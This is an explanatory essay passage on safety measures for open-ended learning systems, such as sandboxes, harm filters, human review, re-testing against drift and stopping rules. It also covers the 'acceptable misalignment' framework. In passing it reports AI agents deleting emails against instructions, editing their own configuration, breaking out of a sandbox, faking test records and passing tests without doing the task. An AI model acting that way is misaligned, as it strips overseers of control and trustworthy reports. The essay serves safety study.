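Most requests are vaguer than "blue objects". Cerdas-Vargas, Romero and Duro (2026), in *From Language to Drives*, wrote 45 vague requests for three jobs, such as "Place the apples where they belong". A language model asks the user questions until the user confirms that it has understood. Other models then divide the job into smaller aims and write a formula for each, called a drive, which falls to zero once the robot achieves the aim. For a red apple that belongs on the right side of the table, where x is its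 position from left to right, the drive is:

drive = max(0, 0.5 − x)

An apple at 0.2 gives a drive of 0.3, and one at 0.6 gives 0.

The questions brought the robot's description of the job much closer to what the researchers had intended, after an average of 4.5 rounds with text alone and 3 when the user also supplied a picture. Even so, an expert rejected 6 of 15 sets of drives for the hardest job, stacking cylinders by size. Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues attribute this to vagueness that remained after the questions. They noticed that the models often produce different drives each time they process a vague request, but essentially the same drives each time for a clear one. A robot could use such differences as a sign that it should ask again.

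A drive can pass inspection and still omit something. The apple formula, at least in its published, simplified form, also gives zero if the apple rolls off the right-hand edge of the table. It has the same kind of flaw as the OMNI-EPIC test that a robot could pass by driving into the target zone without the cube.

It is also unclear how far builders can steer an open-ended search by changing its incentives. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest testing this by giving a program an exactly specified goal and training it to choose incentives that lead the search to that goal. If the program failed even with an exact goal, builders with vaguer goals would be unlikely to succeed this way.

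### Limiting what the system can reach

A purpose directs learning but doesn't block any actions. A builder can also run the system in a sandbox, an environment that keeps it from affecting anything outside, and withhold permissions it doesn't need. Sheth and colleagues recommend this while oversight methods mature. The builder doesn't have to foresee what the system will invent, because these limits apply to any task it sets itself. For example, an agent without access to email can't delete anyone's messages.

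As with The AI Scientist's time limits, any restriction should be kept where the system can't change or lose it. Sheth and colleagues describe an agent built with OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, and instructed to ask its user before acting on emails. When the agent's working memory filled up, the program condensed it and lost the instruction. The agent began deleting emails, and the user couldn't stop it remotely. Another OpenClaw agent scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the resulting change in behaviour for two weeks. Permission to read emails but not delete them would have prevented the first incident, and a configuration file the agent couldn't edit would have prevented the second. Sandboxes can fail too, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation.

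A system in a sandbox can discover only what the sandbox allows, and what it learns may not work elsewhere. Ecoffet and colleagues expect many near-term risks to come from moving agents out of simulations into the real world. They suggest studying this transfer inexpensively by training agents in a rough simulation, then testing them in a more accurate one. For example, researchers could rebuild POET's obstacle courses in a more realistic physics engine. This would reveal agents that depend on quirks of the first simulation, but not those that depend on something both simulations get wrong.

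A more precise limit would let the system explore widely without trying anything dangerous. Ecoffet and colleagues propose two benchmarks for this. In the simpler one, a search has to find as many new robot behaviours as possible without testing any that hit a wall. In the other, some cells of a MAP-Elites grid are desirable and some are forbidden, and the search has to find good solutions for the desirable cells without finding any for the forbidden ones. Both are difficult because the search must predict whether a behaviour is dangerous before trying it.

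Sheth and colleagues suggest keeping the search within a small distance of behaviour already known to be safe. Related methods exist for ordinary reinforcement learning, where danger may have a simple definition, such as a collision. This approach rules out large leaps. If each safe result extends the permitted region, the search can still travel far in small steps, but it can also reach something dangerous. The measure of distance must also reflect harm, since a small change to a molecule can make it poisonous.

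### Judging harm separately, before training

If a system combines interest and harm into a single score, high interest can offset harm. For example, if the score is interest minus harm, a task with an interest of 9 and a harm of 4 scores 5 and ranks above a harmless task with an interest of 4. A large penalty helps only until some reward exceeds it. Despite a 10-point penalty for waking people at night, the robot would still do so if it earned 11 points. Baldassarre and colleagues describe a stricter arrangement in which the robot must satisfy its high-priority desires to a set level before it pursues any others.

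A harm check should be able to reject a task no matter how interesting it is, and remove it completely. OMNI still gives the agent a little practice on boring tasks, which is sensible, but the agent should get no practice on dangerous ones.

The check also needs its own prompt, since a model asked only about interest may overlook harm it could otherwise recognize. OMNI-EPIC has no such check and only asks the proposer for harmless designs. The checking model should read the task's code as well, because a misleading description can cause it to misjudge the task, as in ACES.

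The harm check should come before training because training gives the agent the skill. If the check comes afterwards, the builder has to remove the skill as well as the task. OMNI-EPIC already judges whether tasks are interesting before training, so adding a harm check there would take little computing time. Sheth and colleagues suggest giving a language model a set of rules that no task may break. They cite evidence that such models can judge compliance with a policy effectively if they first reason for long enough.

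The larger problem is that the filter also rejects harmless tasks. Suppose a system proposes 10,000 tasks, 10 of them harmful, and the filter catches 95% of the harmful tasks but wrongly rejects 5% of the harmless ones. On average, it would block 9.5 harmful tasks and about 500 harmless ones. These mistakes probably wouldn't be spread evenly across subjects. Work on an antidote resembles work on a poison, so the filter might block much of the research that could protect people.

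### Having people review samples

People can catch harms that a filter misses, and they can decide which results the system may build on. Sheth and colleagues propose both. Control over the archive of results is especially useful because removing a dangerous entry early also prevents the tasks that would have been built on it.

Since people can't read everything, Sheth and colleagues propose several layers of review. A program that needs little compute screens every task and sends doubtful ones to a more capable model, which sends the hardest cases to a person. If the program flags 500 of 10,000 tasks and the model sends 50 of those to a person, reviewing them at two minutes each takes under two hours. But a person who sees only flagged tasks will never discover what the program misses, so the reviewer also needs a random sample of unflagged tasks.

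Ecoffet and colleagues ask which kinds of human input give the most control for the least effort. People could select results, change the incentives during a run, stop a dangerous agent, or breed the finished agents further. An earlier experiment had combined human selection with novelty search, which made the search more efficient. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest testing whether such combinations also make the results safer, and whether a learned model of human preferences could replace some of the human input. OMNI and the story-writing experiment have since used language models to rate interest and quality, but not harm.

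Reviewers also have to understand what an open-ended search produces, which might include a new kind of neural network. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that current methods of interpreting networks often suit only particular designs and need a lot of manual work. They propose first trying these methods on agents from existing open-ended searches, and eventually automating the analysis.

Sheth and colleagues suggest having the system explain its reasoning in plain language and limiting how much more complex each result may be than the last. But the explanations can be false, as when the Darwin Gödel Machine's language model wrote records of tests it hadn't run. A limit on complexity doesn't depend on the explanations being true, but it could rule out valuable discoveries that are much more complex than earlier results.

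### Re-testing as the archive grows

A filter that works well at the start may not stay that way. Suppose exploration drifts towards more dangerous subjects until 2% of proposals are harmful, and the filter now catches only 80% of them because they differ from the examples its builder tested it on. The rates in both columns are invented:

| | At the start | After the drift |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks proposed | 10,000 | 10,000 |
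| Harmful tasks | 10 (0.1%) | 200 (2%) |
| Share the filter catches | 95% | 80% |
| Harmful tasks blocked | 9.5 | 160 |
| Harmful tasks expected to pass | 0.5 | 40 |

The filter lets through 80 times as many harmful tasks, because the system proposes 20 times as many and the filter misses 20% of them instead of 5%. An examiner who approved the filter at the start could have measured everything in the first column correctly without learning anything about the second.

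In an open-ended system, harmful tasks that pass the filter could easily become stepping stones to other harmful tasks, and the search for novelty could lead away from the kinds of task the builder tested the filter on. Neither is inevitable, since a system that keeps inventing board games might never propose anything dangerous.

Human review would often miss the drift. The 40 harmful tasks are mixed in with roughly 9,800 harmless ones, so a random sample of 100 accepted tasks has only about a one-in-three chance of including any of them. For a 95% chance, the sample would need about 710 tasks, and the reviewer would still have to recognise the harmful ones.

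Testing the filter directly takes less work. The builder can collect 100 harmful tasks that resemble what the system now proposes and count how many the filter catches. If the true rate is 80%, the result will typically be off by about 4 percentage points, which is accurate enough to tell 80% from 95%. The tasks have to be new, because the filter may still catch 95% of the original test set.

Sheth and colleagues propose tests that change as the system changes, along with searches for ways to make the whole exploration process go wrong. Researchers have tried parts of this. Rainbow Teaming generates new attacks automatically, but it tests a fixed model. The experiments with self-training models measured refusals during training. Most of the decline in refusals came early, so a builder who re-tested only at the end would have found the problem late.

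Ecoffet and colleagues propose splitting a search into copies. This could also help a builder decide how often to re-test, since tests become outdated sooner if the copies diverge quickly. Earlier researchers studied the role of chance in artificial evolution, but not with safety in mind.

Sheth and colleagues also want oversight that adapts. They suggest an overseer that keeps learning alongside the system so that it can judge new kinds of results. Such an overseer might detect dangers that a fixed filter misses, but its standards could drift along with the system. A builder could guard against this by keeping a set of cases that people have judged and checking that the overseer still judges them the same way. Sheth and colleagues also suggest updating the system's rewards as people's feedback changes, though they acknowledge that current methods for this mostly suit systems with limited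 tasks.

All this testing takes time. Sheth and colleagues argue that safety, speed and novelty form an "impossible triangle", in which improving any two must make the third worse. As evidence they cite OpenClaw, whose users contributed over 5,400 add-on skills within 60 days of its launch, while a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities in the collection. This shows that safety work can fall behind fast growth, but not that it always must. A badly designed system can often improve all three, and the trade-off becomes unavoidable only once the builder has made the easy improvements. For example, a program that rejects broken tasks before training could save time, prevent some accidents and leave more room for new tasks.

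### Setting conditions for stopping

It makes sense to choose the stopping conditions before the run, since a builder with promising results will be tempted to explain away a warning. Some warnings are easy to measure. In the example above, the builder can't see the 40 harmful tasks that pass the filter but can count those it blocks. The blocked count rises from about 10 to 160, so a rule to stop at 50 confirmed cases per 10,000 proposals would end the run before the drift went that far.

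This rule fails if the filter gets much worse. If the filter caught only 5% of the 200 harmful tasks, it would block 10, about the same as at the start, and let 190 through. The builder therefore needs a second rule based on fresh tests of the filter, such as stopping the run if the filter catches less than 90% of harmful tasks. A third rule could stop the run when reviewers can no longer explain what the results do. As the OpenClaw user found out too late, the stop must also work without the agent's cooperation.

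If the archive records which task led to which, a builder who stops a run can delete a dangerous entry and everything that came from it, then continue from the rest. This is harder when one agent has learned all the tasks, because its skills aren't stored separately. The builder then needs copies of the agent saved before the problem began.

Sheth and colleagues also want limits on computing time, since an open-ended system may run for a long time and produce nothing useful. But such limits can end a search before it finds something useful. They report that FunSearch, a system that uses a language model to evolve programs, needed about a million iterations to discover a useful new method for packing items into bins. A builder who stopped it after 100,000 iterations without a result would have missed the discovery. Rules that respond to signs of danger interfere less, because they don't penalise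 a search merely for being slow.

### Accepting some misalignment

Some unwanted behaviour will get past these safeguards. In *Acceptable Misalignment*, van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026) argue that full alignment is impossible in theory and in practice, for four reasons. It is unclear who may choose values on everyone's behalf. A short list of values leaves too much open to interpretation, while a long one may contain conflicts. Values change over time. Finally, engineers may be unable to teach a robot human values with all their exceptions and background assumptions.

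They conclude that builders should ask when the remaining misalignment is acceptable, and compare the problem to designing a playground. Children will fall whatever the designer does, but the designer can keep the equipment low and the ground soft. The risk that remains has to meet three conditions:

- It is limited. This depends on how likely and severe the harm is, how many people it could affect, how vulnerable they are, and whether anyone could undo it. A low probability doesn't make a catastrophe acceptable, but frequent small failures may be tolerable if they are easy to repair.
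- It is justified. The builder has to show who bears the risk, who had the power to accept it, and who can get protection or compensation. Approval by a company, or even by a majority, isn't enough.
- It is open to revision. Hotter summers have made some playground equipment hot enough to burn children, so a judgement that was once right can become wrong.

To meet these conditions, van Lier and colleagues propose releasing a robot in four stages:

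1. Developers test the robot and make its appearance match its abilities, for example by removing eyes that can't see.
2. Experts and stakeholders decide where it may work. They can reject it, change its surroundings or send it back to the developers.
3. The robot learns in an organisation such as a museum or hospital, gradually and under several overseers, who phase out unwanted behaviour.
4. Private users may have the robot, but it can learn only within the limits set in the third stage.

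They present this as a framework and haven't tested it on a robot.

Their four reasons support well the claim that nobody can be sure a robot that keeps learning will never misbehave, which is all the case for staged release requires. They don't prove the stronger claim that full alignment is impossible in every case. No robot can satisfy everyone when people want incompatible things, but a robot that sorts one person's fruit might do exactly what that person wants.

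The proposal is also less of a break with current work than van Lier and colleagues suggest. They correctly object that a closely aligned robot may still do something unacceptable, but under their own framework, builders should still reduce misalignment as far as they reasonably can at every stage. The framework adds a separate decision about whether the result is good enough to release.

The limits on learning in private homes raise a harder problem. If they allow only behaviour the overseers have already seen, the robot can no longer learn anything new to them, so its learning stops being open-ended. If they also allow similar behaviour, something has to judge what is similar and harmless in a home no overseer has visited. The framework then depends on the same kind of filter as before, which could again become less accurate as the robot learns.

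Van Lier and colleagues draw some reassurance from animals. People live safely with dogs without sharing their values, partly because a dog's body and past behaviour show roughly what it can do. If a household robot malfunctions, they suggest, a team could remove it, much as authorities deal with an aggressive dog. But robots, unlike dogs, can share software. If a million of them received the same faulty update, they could all misbehave on the same day, and no team could collect them in time. A system that writes code or designs molecules also has no body from which people could guess its limits. Van Lier and colleagues leave open how far the framework applies to systems based on language models.

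### Who decides what is acceptable

Deciding which risks are acceptable again raises the difficulty of choosing whose values count. In the second stage, van Lier and colleagues give this decision to a group that could include practitioners, regulators, social scientists, ethicists and other stakeholders. In the third, people connected with the organisation set the standards for the robot's behaviour. Van Lier and colleagues don't specify who chooses the members or what happens when the members disagree.

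These groups do have an easier job than anyone trying to choose values for all of humanity, because they judge one robot with one role in one place, where it is fairly clear whom the robot will affect. Nurses and patients may agree that a robot shouldn't enter a room without knocking even if they agree on little else. The groups can also change their minds after watching the robot, as the user did in the thought experiment about night visits.

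But agreement within a group can leave out the people who bear the risk. A hospital that saves money by using a robot has a reason to accept the risk to its patients, and patients can hardly refuse if it is the only hospital nearby. The justification condition rules out this kind of approval in principle, but someone independent of the hospital has to enforce it. Letting patients' representatives veto a release and requiring the group to publish its reasons would help.

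Existing rules leave much of this open. According to van Lier and colleagues, the EU's AI Act calls for providers of high-risk systems to ensure that the remaining risk is judged acceptable, but it doesn't fully settle how to judge this. The risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology leaves the level of tolerable risk to organisations, communities and regulators. Van Lier and colleagues don't say who should oversee the four stages or which laws would make builders follow them. Until someone has the authority to enforce the stages, a company can skip one.
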